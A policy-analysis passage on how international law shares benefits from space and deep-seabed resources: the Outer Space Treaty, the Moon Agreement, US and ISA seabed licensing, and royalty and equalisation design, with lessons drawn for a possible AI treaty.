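The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is binding law, and 113 states had ratified it by 2023. It contains a duty to benefit every country, but it sets no payment rate, names no body to collect payments, and has no equivalent of the Plant Treaty's standard contract, which sets out what a seed company owes. No state has ever paid another anything under the Outer Space Treaty, and at least four have passed laws that let companies keep what they mine in space.

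### What the benefit clause leaves undefined

Article I requires the exploration and use of outer space to be "for the benefit and in the interests of all countries", whatever their level of development, and calls it "the province of all mankind". It also leaves every state free to explore and use space. Under Article II, no state may appropriate the Moon or any other part of outer space by claiming sovereignty, by "use or occupation", or by any other means.

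Suppose an American company mines ice near the Moon's south pole and sells it to other missions as rocket fuel. The treaty makes the US government responsible for the company's conduct in space, but it isn't clear what either owes. The "benefit" could be a share of the revenue, the company's survey data or just the chance to buy fuel. It could go to all countries equally or to the poorest first, and it could be due at launch, at the first sale or at the first profit.

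Deplano (2023), in *Inclusive Space Law*, finds that the drafting history does little to clarify the clause. Its forerunner, in a 1963 Soviet draft, was just as vague. Delegates' statements suggest they were thinking of scientific data and research findings.

Some states have read Article I as imposing a legal duty to share. In the mid-1980s they argued that an equal right to benefit from space meant little to a country without rockets or satellites, so spacefaring states had to cooperate with developing countries and transfer technology to them. Deplano objects that this reading would make any mission flown without a developing country as partner a breach of the treaty, including the Apollo landings. Under a narrower version, put forward since about 2000, an international body would share out the resources that miners extract. This resembles the seabed regime, but the Outer Space Treaty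 creates no counterpart to the ISA.

On a much weaker reading, states only have to keep space open to everyone and avoid harming each other. Several delegations have argued that any orderly and careful exploration benefits all countries because it adds to knowledge. This reading fits what states do, but it lets whoever carries out an activity decide whether it counts as a benefit. The ice company would owe nothing as long as it left room for others.

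States have mostly ignored the clause, so other scholars regard it as a moral commitment about what space exploration is for. The word "shall" is evidence against this reading. But it makes little practical difference to Niger whether the ice company has a moral duty to share or a legal duty it can meet by being careful.

Even if the duty to share is real, it is hard to see who could enforce it. Deplano argues that only a state injured by a breach could bring a claim, and without criteria for dividing the benefits, no state can show that it received less than its due. She proposes a proportionality test to decide, case by case, how much an operator owes. A court could apply this test, but courts have played almost no part in developing space law.

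### The Moon Agreement

States tried to fill the gap in 1979 with a separate treaty, the Moon Agreement. Article 11 makes the Moon and its natural resources the common heritage of mankind, and the agreement also covers the other bodies of the solar system. No one may own the resources "in place", which leaves open whether a company can own ice it has extracted.

Article 11 also postpones the hardest part, which is setting up an international regime for mining. The parties undertake to do this when mining is "about to become feasible". One purpose of the regime is to share the benefits equitably among the parties, with special consideration both for the needs of developing countries and for the efforts of countries that contributed to exploring the Moon. Niger and the United States could each claim special consideration, and the article gives no weights for deciding between them.

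The postponement made agreement possible after years of stalemate, but governments had to accept the principle before they knew what it would require of them. The L5 Society, an American group that wanted people to settle in space, lobbied against ratification. Opponents feared that the future regime would resemble the seabed authority then under negotiation, and that companies wouldn't invest without knowing the terms. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union signed.

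Jakhu, Hobe and Freeland (2010) considered most of the criticism unjustified and argued that agreed rules would help attract investment as well as prevent conflict. They have a point, since the agreement imposes no payment and its parties would have negotiated the regime. But joining meant an open-ended commitment for a spacefaring state, which lost nothing by staying out because the other members had no mining income to share.

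In its *Resolution Adopted by the General Assembly* (1979), the UN General Assembly hoped for "the widest possible adherence" to the Moon Agreement. The agreement needed only five ratifications to enter into force but didn't get them until 1984. Mayer (2022), in *The Moon Agreement Forty Years Later*, counted eighteen parties in January 2018, none of which launched its own astronauts or planned to. Saudi Arabia gave notice of withdrawal in January 2023 and left a year later, reducing the number to seventeen. Most developing countries never joined either, although the sharing rule was supposed to help them.

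### The 1996 declaration

The campaign for compulsory cooperation ended in a General Assembly declaration in December 1996. Under the declaration, states should take "particular account" of the needs of developing countries, but they are free to decide all aspects of their cooperation "on an equitable and mutually acceptable basis", so a spacefaring state can refuse any terms it dislikes. The declaration isn't legally binding. Some lawyers treat it as an authoritative interpretation of Article I because the Assembly adopted it by consensus, but Deplano points out that consensus only means nobody formally objected.

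Demands for mandatory technology transfer have almost disappeared since then, and countries that want technology negotiate for it. In 2013, for example, a French company that was to build a satellite for Brazil agreed to train selected Brazilian engineers and hand over a limited amount of technology. Brazil got these terms as a customer, so a country that can't afford a satellite can't get them this way.

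### How national laws gave companies title

While the UN discussed cooperation, four governments addressed whether a company would own what it extracted, the question that mattered most to investors.

| Country and year | What the law allows | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2015 | Citizens may own, use and sell the space resources they obtain | Compliance with US law and international obligations |
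| Luxembourg, 2017 | Space resources can be owned | Government authorisation of the mission |
| United Arab Emirates, 2019 | Operators may acquire and trade space resources | A permit, on terms set by the cabinet |
| Japan, 2021 | A company owns what it extracts under an approved plan | A licence |

None of the four laws requires a company to set anything aside for other countries.

Supporters of these laws argue that someone can own what they extract without owning the ground it came from, as with fish caught on the high seas. The United States and the Soviet Union both kept the rocks they brought back from the Moon. Congress also stated in the US law that the country was not claiming sovereignty over any celestial body.

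But Article II forbids appropriation by "use" as well as by a claim of sovereignty. A company that removes all the ice from a crater leaves none for anyone else, even if it never claims the crater. O'Brien (2021), in *Exclusion or Sharing?*, argues that Article II already makes outer space a common-pool resource in law, meaning that it is open to many users but each one's use leaves less for the rest. He proposes governing it through an agreement under Article 11 of the Moon Agreement.

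In April 2020, President Trump signed an order stating that the United States did not view outer space as a "global commons". That October, the US and seven other countries signed the Artemis Accords, a set of political commitments for exploring the Moon and beyond. The eight included all four countries in the table, although Japan had not yet passed its law. In section 10, signatories affirm that extracting space resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation". They also promise to use their experience to help develop international rules, but the section has no provision for sharing proceeds.

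NASA then set a small precedent by agreeing to buy lunar soil from several companies, in one case for $1. The purpose was to establish that a company could own lunar soil and sell it.

The Accords had 54 signatories in May 2025. Uzbekistan became the 77th on 19 October 2026 (Shaw, 2026, *NASA Welcomes Uzbekistan as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*). The Accords aren't legally binding, but lawyers can look to what states do under a treaty when its wording is unclear. Each new signature therefore makes it harder to argue that Article II forbids private ownership of extracted resources.

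Russia and China have not signed. Russia's space agency, Roscosmos, condemned the 2020 order as an attempt to expropriate outer space. The *Report of the Legal Subcommittee on its sixty-fourth session* (2025), from the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS), records one delegation's procedural objection that the interpretation of the space treaties concerns every party, so states should settle it in the committee.

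This dispute is less about sharing than it appears. China and Russia are planning their own International Lunar Research Station, which 17 states and international organisations had joined by May 2025. Deplano reports that both this project and Artemis expect to use lunar resources on a first-come, first-served basis and to share scientific findings where appropriate. Joining either project would not give Niger a right to any of the proceeds.

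### The UN draft principles

COPUOS created a working group on space resources in 2021. Its mandate, published in UNOOSA's *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities*, is to produce recommended principles by 2027, which the General Assembly might then adopt. The mandate lists benefit sharing only as a possible subject for further work.

Steven Freeland, one of the three lawyers who defended the Moon Agreement in 2010, chairs the group. He and his vice-chair split their July 2025 draft, *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* (Freeland and Ahmed, 2025), into text that members broadly accepted and text on which they had no common understanding. The accepted text mostly restates the 1967 treaty, including the benefit clause and the ban on national appropriation.

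The disputed part contains the Accords' sentence on extraction almost word for word. It also lists many topics that states might take up later, including rules for "an equitable sharing among States of benefits" and the transfer of technology to developing countries. Members had therefore not agreed even to name benefit sharing as a topic for future discussion, although their mandate already named it. One member separately proposed that states explore ways of sharing benefits under UN auspices, and another wanted them to consider a special international body to check compliance. The group had not yet discussed either proposal in detail.

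Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) shows that the extraction sentence was still in dispute in October 2025. In April 2026 Freeland told the legal subcommittee that he and his vice-chair would circulate a consolidated draft by early September. The working group would then hold up to six more meetings, starting on 24 September, and aim for consensus by 2027, according to the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*.

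Under the consensus rule, a single state can block either the extraction clause or the sharing clause. If the extraction clause fails, a company with a Japanese licence can still rely on Japanese law, but no national law entitles poor countries to a share if the sharing clause fails.

### What states have shared

Countries without space programmes have still gained a good deal from space. The National Space Society's *Benefit Sharing of Space Development and Space Resources* (2025) gives GPS and weather forecasts as examples of benefits that are essentially free. In 2008 the US made its archive of Landsat satellite images free to everyone. Since 2018 the European Union has supported satellite services for air traffic in 18 African countries, and Japan agreed that year to work with Rwanda on small satellites.

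These benefits are valuable but poor evidence that Article I works. The US built GPS for its armed forces, and serving an extra user in Niamey costs it nothing. The African and Rwandan projects were voluntary, so Europe and Japan chose the partners and the terms.

Orbital positions are a better example of a binding duty. A satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, stays over the same spot on the ground. Satellites too close together on the same frequencies interfere with each other, which limits the number of useful positions. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, originally gave priority to whichever state filed first. Developing countries feared that the orbit would fill up before they could afford a satellite, and in 1976 several equatorial states, including Colombia and Indonesia, claimed sovereignty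 over the parts above their territory.

Other states rejected that claim, but the developing countries did win reserved orbital positions. Under a plan that ITU members adopted in 1988, each country has at least one position, with specified frequencies, for a satellite serving its own territory. First come, first served still applies in most other frequency bands.

The plan specifies what each country gets, so Niger can point to its entry if another country's satellite threatens to interfere. States with many satellites also have a selfish reason to respect the system, since they need others to keep off their frequencies. The ice company has no comparable need for Niger's cooperation. But the plan reserves only a place in orbit, and a satellite and its launch can easily cost more than $100 million. Many countries have never used their positions.

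### Signs that a sharing clause is failing

An AI treaty could easily copy the wording of Article I. Drafters could test such a clause before signing by asking what a state or company would have to do to break it. There was no agreed answer for the Outer Space Treaty in 1967, and there still isn't. If an AI treaty only required developers to work for the benefit of all countries, a company could claim to comply by offering a free version of its chatbot.

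A promise to settle the terms later is a warning sign when it has no date. The wording "about to become feasible" allowed every government to say the time hadn't come. By the time companies were planning to mine, their governments had already promised them ownership. A sharing rule adopted now would take away something those companies expect to keep.

Another test of a sharing treaty is whether the states able to exploit the resource have joined it. The Moon Agreement failed this test as soon as it entered into force. The Outer Space Treaty passes, since all the major space powers belong, but they could join comfortably because its benefit clause required nothing specific. High membership is therefore reassuring only if the duty would require members to give something up.

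National laws are better evidence than speeches at the UN of whether governments consider a duty to share binding. A government that legislates on space resources has to decide what its companies may keep, and if the law leaves out the duty to share, the government probably doesn't consider itself bound by it.

No company has yet sold lunar ice, so the absence of payments in space is weaker evidence that a duty to share doesn't bind than the same absence would be in AI. AI companies already earn revenue, so if a sharing clause produced no money within a few years, a lack of revenue could not explain it.

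## Keeping the strongest states in: the 1994 seabed bargain and US licensing outside it

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) required far more of states than the Outer Space Treaty did, and the United States refused to join. In 1994 the other states rewrote the mining terms, largely to meet American objections. Most industrial countries then joined, but the United States still hasn't. Since 2025 its government has been processing applications to mine the Area under American law.

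### The 1982 design

Under Part XI of the convention, companies and states would mine under contract to the International Seabed Authority (ISA), and so would the Enterprise, the ISA's own mining business. A company applying for a site had to propose an area large enough for two mines and divide it into halves of equal estimated value. The ISA then chose one half to reserve for the Enterprise or for developing countries. The company knew more than the ISA about where the ore was, but it had no reason to make one half worse, because it might be left with that half.

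Member states were also to finance the Enterprise's first mine, half with interest-free loans and half by guaranteeing its debts. If the Enterprise couldn't buy suitable technology on the open market, its competitors had to supply theirs on "fair and reasonable commercial terms". That duty was to last until ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production.

Production limits protected countries that mined the same metals on land. For up to 25 years, seabed miners could supply only the growth in world nickel demand over the five years before mining began, plus 60 percent of the growth after that. If demand rose by 20,000 tonnes a year, the ceiling in the first year of mining would be 112,000 tonnes, of which 38,000 were reserved for the Enterprise.

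### The American refusal

The conference adopted the convention in April 1982 by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it, and in July President Reagan announced that he would not sign. He accepted most of the text, including the rules on navigation, but objected to the production limits, the forced sale of private technology and the limited US influence over the ISA's decisions. He also objected that, some twenty years after mining began, three-quarters of the member states could change the mining system for everyone, including members that had voted no. Such a change would have bound the United States without the Senate's consent, which the country requires for treaties.

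Britain and West Germany didn't sign either. All three countries had an alternative because they had already passed their own seabed mining laws. The American law, the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980, treats mining as a freedom of the high seas, like fishing, and disclaims any sovereignty over the seabed. It lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US ocean agency, license American companies.

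Congress meant the law as a stopgap until a treaty took effect. The law included a sharing rule under which miners would pay a tax worth 0.75 percent of the value of their metals into a trust fund, which the United States could use to meet its obligations under a future treaty. The tax expired in 1990, before anyone had mined anything, so an American company that starts mining now would owe other countries nothing.

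France, Japan and Italy passed similar laws, and in 1984 eight Western countries agreed not to license sites that another of them had already licensed. A company's main rivals would therefore respect its site, though states outside the group had made no such commitment. This gave the company part of what an ISA contract offered without paying the ISA.

### What the 1994 Agreement changed

By late 1993 UNCLOS had the sixty ratifications it needed to enter into force, nearly all of them from developing countries. Few of the new authority's members would have been able to pay for it, and almost none would have been able to mine. Metal prices had also fallen, which made the fight over production limits look premature. Talks that the UN secretary-general had opened in 1990 ended in July 1994 with an agreement that overrides Part XI wherever the two conflict.

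| Subject | 1982 text | After the 1994 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The Enterprise | Member states finance its first mine | No duty to finance it; it starts through joint ventures |
| Technology | Miners must supply it to the Enterprise | The Enterprise buys it on the market; the ISA may ask miners and their governments to cooperate |
| Production | Ceiling tied to nickel demand | No ceiling; trade rules against subsidies apply |
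| Amendments | Three-quarters of members can bind the rest after a review | That review procedure no longer applies |
| Voting in the Council, the ISA's 36-member executive | Majorities that vary by subject | Two-thirds, but a majority of any one interest group can block |
| Payments | Detailed rates, and $1 million a year from the start of a contract | General principles, with rates left to the mining code |
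| Reserved sites and the duty to share | Yes | Unchanged in principle |

The voting change gave the large economies a veto. The group of major metal consumers has four seats, and any three of its members can block a decision. The agreement also guaranteed one of those seats to the state with the largest economy in 1994, the United States, if it joined. It still has not joined. In July 2026 the ISA's members elected Italy to the group on the understanding that Italy would step aside if the United States joined, according to *2nd Part of the 31st Annual Session of the International Seabed Authority* (2026), a meeting report by IISD, an institute that follows UN negotiations.

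Germany joined in 1994, and Japan, France, China, Britain and Russia had all followed by 1997. The ISA now has 172 member states, plus the European Union, Niue, the Cook Islands and Palestine. President Clinton signed the 1994 Agreement and sent it to the Senate with the convention, but the Senate has never voted on them.

### Did the bargain save the regime or empty it?

Critics of the bargain can point to the Enterprise, which was supposed to let poor countries mine for themselves. In 2026 it has an interim director-general and a budget of $794,500 for the next two years, but it has no mine. The reserved sites have survived, but a developing country can sponsor a foreign-owned company to explore one. Nauru sponsored Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI) and Tonga sponsored Tonga Offshore Mining Ltd. (TOML). The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, now wholly owns both.

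The 1982 terms, however, would probably have delivered no more than the 1994 ones. They depended on technology and loans from countries that were refusing to join, and the Enterprise would have put borrowed money into an industry that still hasn't produced anything commercially. The 1994 agreement also kept Article 140's duty to share and the ban on appropriation.

The bargain also brought in the seven countries that had agreed in 1984 to respect American licences. All of them now belong to the ISA and have accepted a treaty that forbids them to recognise mining rights acquired outside it. A company with an American licence is therefore more isolated today than it would have been in 1985. This is the best evidence that the 1994 Agreement saved the regime, even though it failed to bring in the United States, the country it was mainly written for.

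The negotiators conceded more than they needed to in one respect. The guaranteed Council seat takes effect only if the United States joins, but the duty to transfer technology ended for every miner at once, whether or not the United States ratified. States negotiating over AI could make more of their concessions conditional. For example, if they offered to drop a technology-transfer clause to win over the United States or China, the clause could stay in force until that country ratified.

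### The unfinished mining code

The ISA has had rules for exploration since 2000 but still has none for commercial mining. To prevent such a delay, the 1994 Agreement lets a state sponsoring a would-be miner demand that the ISA finish the rules within two years. If the ISA misses that deadline, it has to consider an application even without them. Nauru made this demand for NORI in 2021. The deadline passed in July 2023 with the rules incomplete.

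The ISA's mining regulations were still incomplete when its July 2026 session ended. IISD reports progress on test mining, on regional environmental plans and on how to tell which state really controls a contractor. Members had not settled royalty rates, the formula for sharing revenue, how to put a price on environmental damage, how to stop one country from acquiring too many sites, or what rights nearby coastal states should have. The Council will next discuss these issues in 2027.

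By the end of that session 46 countries supported a moratorium or a precautionary pause on mining. They argue that scientists know too little about deep-sea life to judge what mining would destroy. Several other members want the code finished quickly. China, Japan, India and Russia opposed even starting an overdue review of the whole regime, because it would take time and money away from the code.

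### The American applications

President Trump's executive order of 24 April 2025 told agencies to speed up seabed mining licences, including for areas outside any country's jurisdiction. Its stated purpose was to secure metals without depending on rival states. The Metals Company applied through an American subsidiary within days. NORI had been planning to apply to the ISA that June.

Under NOAA's old rules, a company had to obtain an exploration licence before applying for a commercial recovery permit. A January 2026 rule lets companies apply for both together. The Metals Company then combined its applications for an area about the size of Sri Lanka (about 65,000 square kilometres) in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a nodule field in the Pacific.

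In *Deep Seabed Mining* (2026), a notice published on 19 August, NOAA declared the application complete, opened 60 days of public comment and set a hearing for 13 October. The next step is certification, a finding that the applicant meets the law's requirements. Hupp (2026) reports in *TMC the metals (NASDAQ:TMC) Announces Quarterly Earnings Results, Hits Expectations* that the company expects a decision by mid-December. Certification would only begin the final environmental review and another round of comment, so mining is not imminent.

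NOAA has already certified a separate application from the company, for exploration only. Two conservation groups, one of them the Center for Biological Diversity, sued over it on 30 September. They say the agency withheld the documents the public needed to comment (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026).

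Applications filed outside the ISA overlap with about 80,000 square kilometres of the sites reserved for the Enterprise. Eden Charles, the Enterprise's interim director-general, told members in July that Pardo would be turning in his grave if those sites were compromised.

### NORI and TOML against the ISA

The ISA has no power over the US government, but it has contracts with other subsidiaries of The Metals Company, NORI and TOML. In July 2025 its Council asked for an inquiry into contractors that might be breaking their obligations. The ISA later asked NORI and TOML whether they had directly or indirectly helped anyone appropriate the seabed outside UNCLOS, or had shared data collected under their contracts. Greenpeace alleges that such data was used in the American application, which covers much of the same seabed.

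The two companies sued on 5 June 2026 in the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in Hamburg. They argued that the ISA had singled them out without a hearing or a clear explanation, and they asked the Chamber to suspend the inquiry.

The Chamber declined to suspend the inquiry. In unanimous orders of 18 July, it told the ISA to follow due process and to explain its questions well enough for the companies to answer them. According to ITLOS's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry* (2026), the Chamber reasoned in NORI's case that it may not second-guess the ISA's discretion but can review whether the procedure was fair.

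Days later the ISA extended NORI's exploration contract for five years. TOML's runs out on 11 January 2027. Antsygina, in *The Order That Changed More Than It Granted*, calls this a first-round win for the companies, but points out that the ISA can still suspend or end a contract over serious, persistent and wilful violations. The hardest issue is whether NORI is responsible for what a sister company does in the United States. The Chamber won't reach it soon, because the ISA's written defence isn't due until 30 March 2027, according to ITLOS's *Calendar of Events*.

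### What binds a state outside the treaty

A treaty binds only the states that join it, but customary law, which grows out of what states do and accept as obligatory, can bind the rest. Those who argue that custom forbids American seabed mining point to the 1970 General Assembly declaration on the common heritage, which the United States voted for, and to the fact that nearly every state has since joined a treaty that bans appropriation of the seabed. The United States answers that the declaration left the details to a treaty it then rejected, and that it has consistently treated mining as a freedom of the high seas. A state that has objected to a customary rule from the start is generally exempt from it, although some lawyers deny that this exemption applies to a rule protecting a commons.

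ISA members are themselves unsure what the law requires. At their July 2026 session, the secretary-general proposed asking the Seabed Disputes Chamber whether non-appropriation is customary law and what members must do about minerals taken outside the regime. Most speakers thought the questions were not ready, and Malta is now collecting views on the wording for 2027. The US delegation said at the same session that US rules have strong environmental standards and that the US had not approved any applications so far.

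Pollution law may bind the United States more firmly. *The plume carries no flag* (Mathlouthi 2026) argues that the duties to prevent harm and assess it in advance are separable from the bargain over who gets the metal, and that they bind non-members as customary law. Sediment stirred up by a collector drifts beyond any licensed area, so the licensing state would be responsible for damage there. This argument looks stronger than the one about ownership because the United States accepts many such duties in its own practice. But these duties would not give Niger a share of the proceeds.

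Members have more practical leverage over the metal. Article 137 of UNCLOS bars them from recognising rights in minerals taken from the Area outside the convention's rules. A member could write this into national law and ban the import or landing of the nodules, much as states close their ports to ships that fish illegally. A coalition of campaign groups has suggested an ISA blacklist of companies.

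The first test could come in Japan, which belongs to the ISA. Hupp reports that The Metals Company may have its nodules processed at a Japanese plant if its planned facility in Brownsville, Texas, is not ready, and that Japan's government plans to pay up to half the cost of converting the Japanese plant. If Japan accepts them, other members will find it harder to insist that nobody may recognise the company's title to the nodules.

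If Japan refused, the company could still try to refine and sell its metal inside the United States. AI developers depend more on foreign customers, who buy access to their models directly. States that wanted a share of AI revenue could therefore charge developers for access to their markets, even if a developer's home government stayed out. This would work only if enough states acted together that leaving their markets would cost the developer more than paying.

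### What each side expects from waiting or leaving

The United States hopes to gain a supply of nickel, cobalt and manganese that China doesn't control, and it would keep any tax on the mining for itself. The Metals Company gains a regulator that wants to approve mining, and it is keeping its ISA contracts in case the American route fails. The company has $123 million in available funds. Reaching first production will take an estimated $300 million, which it will share with its engineering partner, Allseas. Lenders and buyers will want to know who legally owns the nodules, so the dispute over title could hurt the company well before any court rules.

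Supporters of a pause want to protect the seabed, but some land-based mining countries may also be better off without seabed mining. According to a consultants' report cited by the campaign group Oceans North, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Indonesia, the Philippines and South Africa could each lose hundreds of millions of dollars a year in mining taxes, and the ISA could not compensate them and still have money left to share. If that is right, Niger loses little by waiting.

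But a pause on mining binds only states that accept it. Every year without a mining code strengthens the companies' argument that the ISA will never let them mine, and most contractors can't seek US licenses as The Metals Company has. Many contractors are spending much less on exploration than they had planned, which they blame on the missing rules.

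## Setting and dividing payments: seabed royalties and the sharing formula

The members of the International Seabed Authority (ISA) have not yet agreed on what a mining company owes or how countries divide the money, but their drafts are detailed enough to estimate what a country like Niger would receive.

### The legal test for a rate

The International Seabed Authority's *Equalization Measures Working Group*, a briefing note for negotiators, sets out the legal limits on payments. Under the 1994 Agreement, payments must be fair both to the ISA and to the contractor, the company or state body that holds the mining contract. Rates must fall within the range charged for the same or similar minerals mined on land, to avoid giving seabed miners an artificial competitive advantage or putting them at a disadvantage. The system should also be simple and cheap to run. Under an annex to UNCLOS, the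 ISA should also earn "optimum revenues", attract investment and treat contractors equally.

The comparison with mining on land limits the ISA most. A government that owns a rich copper deposit can charge whatever companies will pay, but the ISA has to stay within the range that such governments charge, even though the seabed's minerals belong to all of mankind. It also can't charge less to get the industry started.

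### Charging on sales or on profit

The ISA could charge a royalty on the value of the metal or take a share of the profit. Suppose a company raises nodules containing $1,000 million of metal in a year and spends $600 million doing so. A 6 percent royalty brings in $60 million, and so does a 15 percent profit share. If costs rise to $950 million, the royalty is still $60 million, which is more than the company's $50 million profit, while the profit share drops to $7.5 million.

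The ISA can check a royalty fairly easily because it only needs to know how much metal the company raised and what it was worth. For a profit share, it also has to audit the company's costs, which the company has a reason to overstate. Even a royalty takes some estimating at first, because nodules have no market price. The draft royalty would apply to the value of the nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese in them, adjusted for the metal that processing fails to recover.

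Negotiators have studied four options:

- a single fixed royalty
- a royalty that starts low and rises after some years
- a royalty that starts low, with a profit share added later
- a royalty that starts low and then moves up and down with metal prices

A low starting rate lets a company recover part of its investment before the full charge begins. Linking the later rate to prices gives the ISA more when prices are high and gives the company some relief when they are low, without any audit of costs. But the price link doesn't help a company whose costs are higher than expected.

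### The MIT model

To compare the options, the ISA had a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) build a cash-flow model of a nodule mine. The model uses assumptions about costs, output and metal prices to calculate what the ISA, the taxing government and the investors would each receive year by year. Negotiators can change the royalty and see how much profit the company would keep.

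In July 2023 Richard Roth presented results for the fourth option. The royalty was 2.5 percent for the first five years of commercial production and between 4.5 and 9.5 percent after that, depending on metal prices.

| Recipient | Result over the life of one mine |
|---|---|
| ISA | $3.7 billion, or 25 percent of pre-tax profit |
| Sponsoring state | $2.6 billion, or 18 percent of pre-tax profit |
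| Contractor | The rest, a return of 15.9 percent a year on its investment after tax |

The model assumed that the sponsoring state, the ISA member that vouches for a contractor, charges a 25 percent corporate income tax. In the model, the ISA and the sponsoring state together take 43 percent of the profit, and negotiators have used this effective tax rate as a target ever since. The 15.9 percent is only a forecast, since no real costs exist yet to compare with the assumed ones.

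Under this division, a sponsoring country as small as Nauru, which has about 12,000 people, would collect 70 percent as much as the ISA collects for the whole world.

Delegates have questioned the model's assumptions. In March 2026 the Intergovernmental Forum on Mining, Minerals, Metals and Sustainable Development (IGF), which advises governments on mining policy, presented an updated version to the ISA's Council. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 9–19 March 2026* (2026), one delegation objected that the model relied on an optimistic scenario designed for investors. India had already complained that the model drew mostly on Pacific data and neglected the Indian Ocean. The IGF's presenter, Thomas Lassourd, accepted that the model was imperfect but thought it useful for exploring outcomes, since the ISA can revise the terms once real data are available.

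### Contractors that pay no tax at home

The 43 percent target depends on sponsors charging tax, and many may not. The African Group, which negotiates for the ISA's African members, pointed out that two of the three published sponsorship agreements exempt the contractor from corporate income tax altogether. Without that tax, the effective rate in the model falls from 43 to 25 percent, well below what miners pay on land. Raising the royalty for all contractors to make up the difference would penalise those whose sponsors do charge tax.

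The proposed solution is an equalisation measure, an extra payment to the ISA from contractors that pay little tax to their sponsors. Negotiators considered three versions.

The African Group wanted an additional royalty, which Roth put at 7 percent of metal value, minus any tax the contractor had paid its sponsoring state. This is easy to calculate, but the 7 percent rate matches a 25 percent tax on profit only if costs turn out as forecast. If costs run higher, the contractor's profit and tax bill fall, so it deducts less from the royalty and owes the ISA more.

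Under an additional profit share, which the IGF helped develop, the ISA would take 25 percent of a company's accumulated profits, minus the tax the company has already paid to its sponsor. Suppose a company spends $1,000 million in its first year and sells nothing. It carries the loss forward with 10 percent added each year as a rough allowance for the cost of capital, so it begins the second year $1,100 million behind. A profit of $500 million that year leaves it $600 million behind, which grows to $660 million. In the third year it makes $800 million, which puts it $140 million ahead. A quarter of that is $35 million, so if the company has paid its sponsor $20 million in tax, it owes the ISA $15 million.

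The commercial contractors proposed a top-up based on the international minimum-tax rules of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A contractor would pay the ISA if its mining business as a whole paid less than 25 percent of its profit in tax, counting taxes in every country where it operates. Sponsoring states have reason to dislike this version because a company could satisfy the rule by paying tax in another country.

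The profit share would give sponsoring states less reason to waive tax. At present, a small state can attract a mining company by offering an exemption, and another state can match the offer. With the profit share, the ISA would collect the money the sponsor gave up and the company's total bill would stay about the same, so the sponsor might as well tax the company itself. Governments competing to host AI companies could also undercut a profit levy by offering exemptions, and a similar credit for taxes paid at home would remove much of their reason to do so.

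However, companies can easily move profit between countries. A contractor with its own refinery could sell nodules to it cheaply, so that the profit appears in whichever country taxes refineries least. Lassourd also warned about "capital-light" companies that rely heavily on subcontractors. At a working group in January 2026, Daniel Wilde of the Commonwealth Secretariat replied that tax authorities had dealt with such problems before, but that the ISA would need its own payment auditors soon after the mining rules took effect. The draft text helps a little by not letting contractors deduct loan interest as a cost, since companies often shift profit by lending money within their own corporate group.

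### What the Council agreed in 2026

By early 2026 most of those involved favoured the additional profit share because they considered it simpler to run and closer to the way governments tax mines on land. The International Seabed Authority's *Summary of Intersessional Meeting of the Equalization Measure Informal Working Group* (2026) records a consensus on the 43 percent rate, but shows that negotiators still had to settle the form and rates of the basic royalty. In March most Council members agreed to take equalisation off their list of outstanding issues. Ocean Mining Intel's *The Council of the International Seabed Authority Advances Negotiations* describes this as agreement in principle. The agreement binds nobody until members adopt the whole code, and in July Brazil suggested the measure might need more work.

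The Council also broadly agreed that the ISA should share in the gain when a company sells its mining rights. If a company spent $100 million on a site and sold its rights for $400 million, the ISA would take a percentage of the $300 million difference. Many members supported an extra royalty for environmental damage, but they disagreed about whether anyone knows enough to set a figure. Some argued that uncertainty was no reason to put the cost at zero. Others wanted more research first, or a clause that would let the ISA add the charge later. The Council reached no consensus on financial incentives for contractors, which several delegations feared would become subsidies.

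There was little progress on the basic royalty. The International Seabed Authority's *Draft regulations on exploitation of Mineral resources in the Area* (2026), prepared for the July session, lists working group proposals on subjects such as submarine cables, corruption and test mining, but none on the royalty rate.

In July the Council discussed how the ISA could later change the payments. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 16 July 2026* (2026) reports an unresolved question about whether a new payment system would apply to existing contracts only if the contractor agreed, and whether that protection should cover every contract or only those for mines already in production. Several delegates wanted to give contractors certainty about rates, and members supported writing a standard for reviewing the rates.

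There is a good argument for predictable royalties, since a company that has paid for ships and a processing plant can't take its money back if the rate doubles. But members are setting the first rates when they know least about the industry. If early contractors can refuse any change, a rate based on a bad forecast could last for decades. As a compromise, the first contracts could include the review date and a maximum increase, so that investors could price the risk before committing money.

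### What comes out before countries share

Mpoto Bombaka and Tippet, in *Equity, Benefit-Sharing and Financial Architecture in the International Seabed Area*, trace where the ISA's income would go under the current proposals. The ISA would first pay its own running costs, then finance its mining business (the Enterprise) and an assistance fund for developing countries whose mines on land lose income to seabed metal. Only the remainder would be available for sharing, and no draft guarantees any country a minimum.

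The first deduction from royalties will cover the ISA's running costs, which members currently pay through yearly contributions totalling about $10.8 million. The poorest members pay very little. Kyrgyzstan, for example, owes $1,061 for 2026, according to the International Seabed Authority's *Report of the Finance Committee* (2026). The maximum for any member is 22 percent of the total, or about $2.4 million. When royalties replace these contributions, the largest economies will therefore save the most, even before a formula that favours the poor is applied to the remaining money.

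Compensation for countries with mines on land could take far more. In July, Oceans North presented modelling to the Council that estimated their losses at $1.9 billion in a peak year of seabed mining, well above the ISA's likely income. The ISA would presumably cover only part of that, but members have not decided how much. The Economic Planning Commission, which is supposed to assess the losses, does not exist yet because the Council failed again in July to agree on how to elect it.

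### The sharing formula

The sharing duty in UNCLOS leaves open how much weight to give to population and how much to poverty. The International Seabed Authority's *Equitable Sharing of Financial and other Economic Benefits from Deep-Seabed Mining*, usually called Technical Study 31, compares several formulas. The one that later proposals have taken up is a geometric mean, the square root of two numbers multiplied together:

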